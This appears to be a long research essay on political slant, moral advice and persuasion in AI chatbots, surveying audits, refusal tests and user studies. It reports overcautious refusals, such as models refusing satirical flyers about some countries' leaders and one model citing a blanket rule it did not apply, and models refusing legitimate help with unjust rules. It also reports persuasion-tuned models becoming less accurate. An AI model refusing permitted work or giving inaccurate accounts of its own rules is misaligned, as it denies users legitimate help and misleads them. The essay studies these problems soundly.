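| Answers | 30 words at most | Essays, speeches, posts and so on | Ordinary chat replies |
| Access | Direct to the model | Direct to the model | Users' own ChatGPT accounts |
| Who judged slant | A reporter | An AI model | Two AI models |
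| Compared with | Left and right arguments | Eight parties' positions | The same user's answers without memory |

### Why the audits disagree

The 30-word limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, because Gemini presented both sides within it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked for longer answers, and readers still saw a left slant in most models. The limit does make it hard to give two sides of an argument, and Anthropic told the Post that Claude normally has more room for context. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

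The wording of the task matters more. Asking whether the US should abolish the death penalty leaves the answer open, but many of the Swedish prompts asked for one side, even in their neutral form. One of the paper's examples asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that follows the instruction will support the euro. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals when the prompt was neutral. Apart from Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, which are changes in opposite political directions. Models can support both left-wing and right-wing proposals in this way, which puts their average position near the middle.

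Whether an answer seems left-wing may also depend on the country. *IssueBench* (2025), by Röttger and colleagues, supplied the writing tasks for the Swedish audit. It combined 212 political issues with 3,916 tasks drawn from real conversations. Bruinsma and colleagues report that all the models in that US test leaned toward the Democrats. They suggest that the models look more centrist in Sweden because Swedish politics is further to the left, for example on taxes and welfare.

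The AI judges may also be slanted. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left material and 2.0% of far-right material, and often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A judge with that leftward error would rate balanced text as too far left. This matters less for the Princeton audit, which compares answers with memory on and off. If the judge places every answer too far left, the error is the same in both conditions and cancels out. The Swedish audit is more exposed to this error, and the check of its AI judge against human coders isn't finished yet.

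### A preference for existing policy

Some slants, such as a preference for existing policies, don't fit on a left–right scale. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo asked models about policy trade-offs and changed only whether a policy was already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of prompts in which a political staffer asks about pausing wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause already existed and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

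Across 28,800 responses, six chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new (University of Waterloo, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, 2026). Differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so they seem to share this preference for existing plans. The researchers found no clear sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating.

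Some caution about change is reasonable, because repealing a policy is disruptive and people may have planned around it. But a gap this large could change a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage. It might advise a town with a low minimum wage not to raise it, and a town that has just raised it not to lower it. Auditors would find a right-wing slant in the first answer and a left-wing slant in the second.

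### Criticism of leaders

In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how ten models handle requests for political criticism (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

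Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of requests about the others. It produced flyers against President Trump and King Charles III in all five attempts, but never one against Xi Jinping. Grok 4 Fast never refused. For some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, the figures in the Board's text conflict with those in its tables.

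The results were more mixed when the Board asked for opinions instead. Models that gave one were more likely to say that people should support the governments of the freer places. But they were less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, often because protesting there is dangerous. Researchers could therefore conclude that models favour democracies or that they protect autocrats, depending on whether they test opinions or flyers.

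The Board couldn't determine the cause. It may be a company's rule, or a pattern in text from countries where people avoid criticising their rulers. The models' own explanations don't help identify it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president, it wrote that it couldn't make flyers targeting "any political figure, regardless of country", but it evidently didn't apply that rule to President Trump. The legal explanation doesn't fit Taiwan, where speech is free. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places.

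### Slant that comes from sources

A chatbot can pass on the political slant of the pages it cites, even if it has none of its own. In September 2026 analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving twelve partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%.

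NewsGuard sells source ratings that appear inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits if people worry about chatbots' sources. Its analysts also built the prompts around these sites, so the 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general. With 24 answers per chatbot, the gap between Copilot's 54.2% and Claude's 50% is one answer. The lack of warnings is the more solid finding, since nearly every answer that cited such a site had none.

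Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. This is what the aggregation view predicts, since it holds that those who write more have more influence on the answers. It also means that a political group can increase its influence on AI answers by publishing more.

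In October, NPR found that ChatGPT had cited sites posing as local news. When its reporters asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann (Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026)). The Beacon belongs to a group of ten sites that each promote one Democrat, and ChatGPT cited the group in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites.

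Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. Both companies could draw on the same web, so the difference probably lies in how each selects pages. Users can protect themselves from this kind of slant more easily than from most others, because they can open the link and see what else the site has published.

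### Slant in help with writing

People also use chatbots to write and edit their own arguments, and a chatbot can help one side more than the other. Bruinsma and colleagues tested this by asking models for texts that called each proposal a good idea or a bad one. GPT complied 83% of the time when asked to argue for a proposal and 98% of the time when asked to argue against it. All six models followed negative instructions more reliably than positive ones. Most of the proposals were for changes, so this may be another form of the preference for existing policy. Critics of reform would get the text they asked for slightly more often than supporters would.

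Editing can introduce a slant that is harder to see. Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot to polish a letter that says "This wage rise will cost my staff their jobs", and it returns "This wage rise may create challenges for some small businesses". The new sentence is more polite, but it no longer makes his claim. If the chatbot keeps the full force of a union organiser's letter, it has favoured one side without expressing any opinion. Auditors who only ask a chatbot questions would miss this. Researchers could find it by giving a chatbot matched letters from both sides and measuring how much it weakens each.

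### Four baselines

Slant is always a difference between an answer and something else:

slant = position of the answer − position of the baseline

Two audits can agree on what an answer contains but disagree on whether it is slanted if they use different baselines for neutrality. Four baselines are common. Under the median voter baseline, an answer is neutral if it matches the view of the person in the middle of public opinion. Under equal space, it is neutral if it gives each side the same number of words or arguments. Under expert consensus, it is neutral if it matches what specialists have found. Under equal approval, which Stray proposes, it is neutral if as many people on one side as on the other accept it as fair.

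Suppose a chatbot answers a question about raising a city's minimum wage in 100 words. It spends 70 words on evidence that few jobs would be lost and 30 on evidence that many would. On a scale from −1 (wholly against the rise) to +1 (wholly in favour), its position is (70 − 30)/100 = +0.4. Suppose also that the city's median voter is mildly in favour, at +0.4, and that seven of the ten best studies found few job losses, which puts the evidence at +0.4 as well. The table compares this answer with one that gives each side 50 words:

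| Baseline | 70–30 answer | 50–50 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter (+0.4) | Neutral | Slanted against the rise by 0.4 |
| Expert consensus (+0.4) | Neutral | Slanted against the rise by 0.4 |
| Equal space (0) | Slanted in favour by 0.4 | Neutral |
| Equal approval | Slanted in favour, if 74% of supporters and 50% of opponents accept it | Neutral, if 63% of each accept it |

In a more conservative city, where the median voter is at −0.2, the 70–30 answer would have a slant of 0.6 on the first baseline, even though the answer and the evidence would be the same.

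The median voter is a poor baseline for facts, because most people can be wrong about what a policy does. It is easier to defend as a baseline for values, but it leaves out everyone who isn't near the middle, and it moves with public opinion. The Post noted that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Those answers were slanted relative to American opinion, and they also failed to give both sides equal space. In a country where most people oppose the death penalty, the same answers would be slanted only in the second sense.

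Equal space is the easiest baseline to measure, but it works well only when both sides have serious arguments. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. Judged by equal space, it was the only neutral model on that question, but few people would think the others biased for leaving the argument out. *IssueBench* likewise accepts that a model should take a consistent stance on some issues.

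Expert consensus is a suitable standard for factual questions on which experts agree. The US Federal Trade Commission relied on a similar idea in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question" (Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*). Identifying a distortion requires knowing the undistorted answer, which is much harder to establish for job losses than for boiling points. Experts also have no special authority over how to weigh lost jobs against higher pay.

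Equal approval is the best of the four for such questions of value, because it relies on the judgment of people on each side instead of assumptions about what would be fair to them. An auditor can use it for the values in an answer and expert consensus for the facts.

Audits that combine accuracy, bias and sourcing into one score can't show how often AI answers favour a political side. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions and reported that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many of the other failed answers favoured a side and how many only cited a weak source.

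## Moral questions and whether there is a fact to report

An audit can show that a chatbot's answer about abortion favours one side, but not whether that side is right. Some philosophers doubt that there are moral facts that could make either side right. If these philosophers are correct, a moral answer can't report a fact the way an answer about ethanol does.

Moral questions usually come mixed with others. Suppose a nurse notices that a colleague has been writing down blood pressure readings he never took, and asks a chatbot whether to report him. Her question has several parts:

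| Part | What she needs to know | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Did he invent the readings? Could a patient come to harm? | Ward records and medical evidence |
| Conventional | Do the hospital's rules or her professional code require a report? | The text of the rules |
| Moral | How much does she owe a friend who may lose his job? Should she follow a rule that seems too harsh? | Disputed |

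The first two parts may be enough to decide the matter. If doctors set doses by those readings and the rules require a report, few people would tell her to keep quiet. But chatbots can misread rules. In BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025), ChatGPT's only error on a test of honesty in medicine was failing to recognise that a requirement was mandatory. It corrected itself when the tester pointed this out, but a nurse who didn't know the rule couldn't have caught the error.

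Chatbots can also give rules too much weight. The philosopher Seth Lazar's group asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and also made requests that deserved a refusal. Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that OpenAI's models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok was willing to help with many of both. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds apart.

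### What a moral answer could report

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, "you should report him" is true or false just as a claim about ethanol is, and an answer is objective if it matches those facts. A whole society can be wrong about them, as realists say slave-owning societies were.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to some group's standards. Reporting the colleague might be right by the standards of the nursing profession and wrong by those of a community that puts loyalty first. On this view, an objective answer accurately describes the standards of a stated group. The reporting and aggregation views then nearly coincide, because a faithful summary of what a group believes is also a report of the moral facts for that group. But a chatbot that mixes many groups' writing may not describe any particular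 group's standards.

Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes instead of describing facts, so saying "that was wrong" is closer to condemning an act than to reporting one. On this view, a moral answer can be objective only in the sense that the attitude it expresses is consistent, well informed and free of self-interest. If a chatbot has no attitudes, its answer imitates the way people express theirs, though it may still help users form their own attitudes.

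Developers can build a chatbot without choosing between these theories. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* includes a passage from the constitution in which Anthropic hopes that Claude, like people, can be ethical in practice without first resolving such questions. But the choice affects how users should interpret a chatbot's confidence. If a chatbot is "90% sure" that she should report him, a realist can read this as the probability that it is right, while for an expressivist it is closer to the strength of a feeling.

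### Why a track record is hard to score

Doctors can check an AI system's skin cancer diagnoses against biopsies, but no comparable test exists for whether a nurse should report her colleague. If she reports him and he loses his job, people who disagreed beforehand can still disagree, because they weigh the outcome differently.

Suppose a chatbot gives yes-or-no answers to 100 moral questions, and two ethicists mark them. The ethicists agree with each other on 70 questions, and the chatbot matches them on 65 of those. On the other 30, it matches the first ethicist 24 times and the second 6 times. The first ethicist therefore gives it a score of 65 + 24 = 89%, and the second gives it 65 + 6 = 71%. Asking more questions would make both scores more precise, but it wouldn't show which ethicist had the right answers.

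*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) concludes that if moral realism is false, nobody can benchmark a model's ethics, because there is no truth to compare it with. That goes too far, since a relativist can still score how well a model describes the standards of a stated group. But the paper is right that anyone who reports a single "accuracy" score is assuming a contested philosophical position.

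In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' ethical competence and found that 52 compared the answers with a reference standard, such as the judgements of experts or online workers. They argue that, except in extreme cases, researchers should stop looking for moral truth and instead test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model reaches acceptable conclusions, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable, but that requires far less agreement than a complete answer key.

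### What could replace a track record

Consistency is the easiest substitute to test, because a chatbot that contradicts itself about reporting the colleague is wrong at least once on any moral view. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models' advice depended on whether a question was framed as "yes" or "no". The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

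Lazar's group tested models' consistency with 100 sets of seven statements, each set ordered from worse to better. A model that ranks saving ten people above saving five, for example, should choose saving ten over some third outcome at least as often as it chooses saving five. The models put the statements in the expected order about 97% of the time, but the best models scored only 70% to 80% for coherence when comparing the statements with other outcomes. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model's values were good, since a chatbot that always put a hospital's reputation first could be entirely consistent.

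One could test a chatbot's impartiality by telling it the same story first as the nurse and then as her colleague. If it sides with whoever is asking, it is flattering its user. But deciding which details should make no difference is itself a moral judgement. A UAB Reporter article (2026) about work by the philosopher Joshua May and others on testing AI's moral competence gives an easy example: a lie is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. It is harder to decide whether friendship should matter. Some people think the nurse should speak to a friend before reporting him, while others would call that favouritism.

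People can come closer to checking whether a model knows the relevant facts. The MoReBench dataset pairs moral dilemmas with philosophers' lists of points that a good analysis should cover. Models' analyses typically scored between 60% and 75% against these lists. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write such lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

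That is impressive, but LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either listing moral considerations is easy for language models, or the test is too lenient to separate strong models from weak ones. The test also measures only whether a model can identify the relevant considerations. Two people can both list patient safety and loyalty and still disagree about which should take priority. Whoever writes up a dilemma has also done much of the moral reasoning already by picking out what is important, as the nurse did when she noticed that the invented readings were worth asking about.

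The last substitute is agreement with people who have thought carefully about the question. A realist can treat that agreement as evidence of truth if those people tend to be right and reached their views independently. For a relativist, it shows what thoughtful members of a group believe, and for an expressivist, it shows which attitudes survive reflection. But careful people disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

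### Delphi and the judgement of the crowd

Delphi, a 2021 system, learned from many ordinary people instead of an expert. Its developers trained a language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from existing datasets labelled by online workers (*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021)). The critique *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that all of these datasets took some or all of their material from Reddit. Much of it came from a forum called "Am I the Asshole", where users vote on who was in the wrong in personal disputes.

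Delphi is an especially clear case of aggregation. Its verdicts summarised what online workers thought about situations often taken from Reddit. Whether those verdicts were a good guide to morality depends on whether the workers' judgments were. Delphi's agreement with the workers also didn't reveal what principles it had learned. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gives the example that killing four people is worse than killing one. Philosophers would all accept that judgment, even if they disagree about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save four.

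Combining people's moral judgements can also produce a contradiction that none of them believes, a risk that Snoswell and colleagues raise. Suppose three people consider the nurse's colleague, and all think that he should be reported only if he falsified records and falsifying records calls for a report:

| | Did he falsify records? | Does that call for a report? | Should she report him? |
|---|---|---|---|
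| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each person is consistent, the majority accepts both reasons for reporting him but rejects the conclusion that he should be reported. A system that learned the majority answer to each question separately would do the same.

### How expert AI moral advice seems

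People often rate AI moral advice highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults compare moral explanations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. The British Psychological Society reported that participants tended to rate GPT-4's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. But university undergraduates had written the human explanations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference in ratings to style.

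In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Nuance was the only quality that showed no significant difference, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

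These ratings show that the advice seemed expert, but they would show it was right only if the raters could recognise good moral advice. Raters may simply prefer advice that matches their own views. Ratings also depend on who people believe is speaking. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that participants agreed less with moral judgements they believed came from an AI, whether or not an AI had made them.

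May and his co-authors distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them for morally relevant reasons. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence. Lazar is more optimistic and considers reasoning about a single written case "either solved or solvable". They disagree partly because a good written analysis doesn't show that the model's reasons produced its conclusion. Snoswell and colleagues found no study that had tested whether they did.

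*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some grounds for May's caution. It classified the explanations of 13 models on a scale of moral development that runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Models of all sizes overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages, but some gave reasons that didn't fit the action they chose. A chatbot could therefore talk to the nurse about human dignity while recommending whatever its training made most likely.

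### Taking a moral view on someone's word

Even if a chatbot gave excellent moral advice, it might be wrong simply to adopt its conclusions. Most people would take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to rely only on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) explains this by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reason in her own words and apply it to similar cases. People usually can't acquire these abilities just by being told the answer.

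If the nurse reports her colleague only because a chatbot told her to, she may do the right thing. But on Hills's account her action lacks moral worth, because she isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. She is also poorly prepared for the next case, such as a colleague who has copied a reading onto the wrong chart by mistake.

Hills discusses several philosophers who have challenged this account. Julia Markovits argues that a patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's advice acts for a good reason, and that someone who follows moral advice can too. Paulina Sliwa thinks most of the oddness comes from the examples. In her view, we are suspicious of trusting someone about eating meat because the question is controversial, or because the person asking seems to be avoiding responsibility. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. She argues that when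 women he knows call someone's behaviour sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why.

Hills accepts that some people do better by following advice than by judging for themselves, though she thinks following advice falls short of the ideal. This seems right, and it limits the objection. If a patient may get the wrong dose tonight, it matters more that the nurse acts correctly than that she understands exactly why.

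### Whether a machine makes deference worse

Hills's objection concerns the listener's understanding, so it applies equally to advice from a priest or a program. Other objections apply more strongly to machines. A friend who has given good advice for years has shown some judgement, and the nurse can hold her answerable for it in a way she can't with a chatbot. Hicks and colleagues accuse chatbots of indifference to truth, and Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) argue in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that this indifference makes deferring to chatbots particularly inappropriate.

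That problem largely disappears if the nurse judges the reasons herself, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who produced it. A chatbot can give her arguments and answer her objections for as long as she likes. But Lazar notes that current models can easily produce a justification for either side, so she can't conclude much from a persuasive case for reporting her colleague until she has also heard the case against it.

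Landes and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people use AI advice in this way. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In the first experiment, with 189 people, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than those who read altruistic advice. Whether they believed the advice came from ChatGPT or a philosopher made no significant difference, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

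In the second, 490 people first chatted with an AI adviser that gave either sensible or useless answers. One useless reply suggested daily interpretive dance to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share. People trusted the useless adviser less, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced them just as much.

The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for a selfish recommendation. A recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, pushed people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice as long as it seems good enough.

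The evidence for deference is a little weaker than that conclusion suggests. The neutral restatement mentioned the $300 offer, which is the main reason to break the promise, so some people may have reconsidered the dilemma for themselves. The stakes were also low and imaginary, so the nurse might think harder about her colleague's job. Still, a chatbot's good arguments can't improve her understanding if she reads only the recommendation.

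## How well users judge AI answers

In experiments by Landes and colleagues, people followed moral advice about as readily when it came with no reasons as when it came with good ones. Nobody could mark that advice right or wrong, but factual questions have known answers, so researchers can measure whether people believe a chatbot more when it is right than when it is wrong.

### What people learn from an explanation

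In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer, which chatbot users don't normally see. The calibration gap is the difference between people and the model in how closely their confidence matches the share of right answers, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

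The experiments involved 301 people in the United States, each of whom judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The table gives the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one:

| Model | The model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
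| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance, which would score 0.50. The models' internal probabilities helped identify doubtful answers, but little of that information reached the people reading the explanations.

People also thought the models were more accurate than they were. For GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 85% of the time could be correct about everyday questions and still look badly overconfident here. The discrimination result is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how high people's confidence was overall.

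In further experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were sensibly less confident when the explanation said "I am not sure" and more confident when it said "I am sure". But their confidence also rose with each step in length, from the barest replies, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was (about 9 words), to GPT-3.5's short explanations (a median of 34 words) and its long ones (115 words). Yet people separated right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (0.54) than with the barest replies (0.57).

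On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always following it.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than they should. Raters in human-feedback training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may make explanations more convincing than the accuracy of the answers justifies. A model also writes its explanation after it gives an answer, and the text most likely to follow an answer is an argument for it.

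### Tests with newer models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test with DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. High school graduates judged its answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of which they couldn't solve themselves. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. Five groups of 25 people saw different material:

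| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

In the paper's table, full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. This conflicts with the claim in the abstract that reasoning and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, correct or not. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements and could easily be off by ten points, so it isn't clear which kind of explanation works best.

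It is clearer that none of the explanations works well. Converted to the scale of the earlier results (half the difference plus 0.50), people scored 0.53 with the answer only and 0.60 with the most useful explanations, which is about what people achieved with GPT-3.5, though on harder problems. People were also poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong.

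AI explanations raised users' confidence in one study but not in another. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw an explanation were no more confident in their decisions than people who saw none. Their confidence was higher when the AI's advice was right, but only by about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale.

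As chatbots become more accurate, believing everything they say does less harm, and poor judgment about which answers to doubt does more. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and a user accepts 68% of its right answers and 47% of its wrong ones, the same rates as the people who saw arguments for and against. She would reject about a third of its answers, and 92% of the rejected answers would be right.

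### Whether people think machines are neutral

People may not examine an answer closely if they assume that a machine has no side to take. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named this assumption the machine heuristic in 2008. This mental shortcut leads people to think that if a machine chose a news story, it must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) traces the idea to a 2001 experiment in which readers rated news as higher in quality, but not more credible, if they believed that a computer had selected it instead of an editor.

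The shortcut can also lead people to judge machines unfavourably. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a questionnaire to measure it, found that people think of machines as expert, efficient and fair, but also as rigid and superfluous.

Older research on advice from algorithms also seems mixed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. In separate experiments, participants estimated a quantity from a picture, forecast a song's popularity, and predicted whether two people would be attracted to each other. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and their accuracy suffered.

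Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts often chose a human forecaster instead, even after seeing the algorithm do better. They did so because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust after seeing them make mistakes. A forecaster finds out how many copies a song sold and can therefore see the algorithm's errors. Chatbot users often get no such feedback. If a chatbot gives the wrong boiling point for a solvent, the answer reads like a correct one, and a user who never measures the boiling point has no reason to lose confidence.

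### The same text with a human or an AI label

Researchers can test the machine heuristic by giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* found that people saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones in political news, which supports the heuristic, but trusted the human journalists more. Apparently people can think a source is impartial and still doubt that it is reliable.

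More recent experiments have mostly found little difference between how readers judge articles attributed to AI and to humans. Waddell gave 820 people a short article about the weather or the stock market, attributed to either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or an "algorithm reporter". Some versions added a political claim, for example that President Biden's policies had caused the market's rise. On a seven-point scale of perceived bias, articles attributed to the algorithm scored 3.11 and those attributed to the reporter 3.22, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers found the articles attributed to the reporter slightly more trustworthy and authentic. Adding a political claim did not change the label's effect on credibility.

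Waddell also asked people whether they agreed that algorithm-written news must be objective, and asked a similar question about bias. The average answer was 2.89 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), so most people probably don't believe that such news must be objective. The result isn't comparable with the 2018 Pew survey, in which 40% of respondents believed that programs can make decisions free of human bias. Someone can think that a program could be unbiased without thinking that every program must be.

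The machine heuristic may still affect people who believe in it. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) asked 233 people to rate short factual posts attributed to a journalist or an AI news bot. The label made no difference overall and mattered only among people who believed strongly in the heuristic. Believers in general saw less bias in the posts and rated them as more accurate. Half the posts were inaccurate, so a general tendency to rate posts as accurate is not a sign of good judgement.

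Labels may matter more when people are judging style. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people favoured literary text by 13.7 percentage points when it was labelled as human-written. AI models judging the same kind of text favoured the human label by 34.3 points, which is a reason to be cautious about using them as neutral graders.

People also notice political slant in chatbots' answers when researchers ask them to look for it, as both Republicans and Democrats did in the study Harrison reported. In a survey experiment in December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people to place ChatGPT on a scale from "a strong left-wing bias" to "a strong right-wing bias" (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026). Most of those who had received no information about its bias had no strong opinion, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to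 think it was biased against their party.

Overall, the evidence doesn't show that people generally believe machines are neutral. Most readers seem to judge a text by what it says and how it sounds, and pay little attention to who or what wrote it.

### How chatbots change beliefs

AI-written messages can change people's minds even when people know that AI wrote them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved or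 how accurate they thought the message was.

In three experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes chatbots persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Post-training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting strategies increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference.

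The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A chatbot can therefore gain influence while becoming less reliable, and listeners don't discount what it says enough to cancel the gain. This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones, since the more persuasive models also made more claims of every kind.

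The same persuasive power can correct mistakes. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT talk to people who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told it to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. After three rounds of conversation, people's agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% of them had given it up completely or switched sides.

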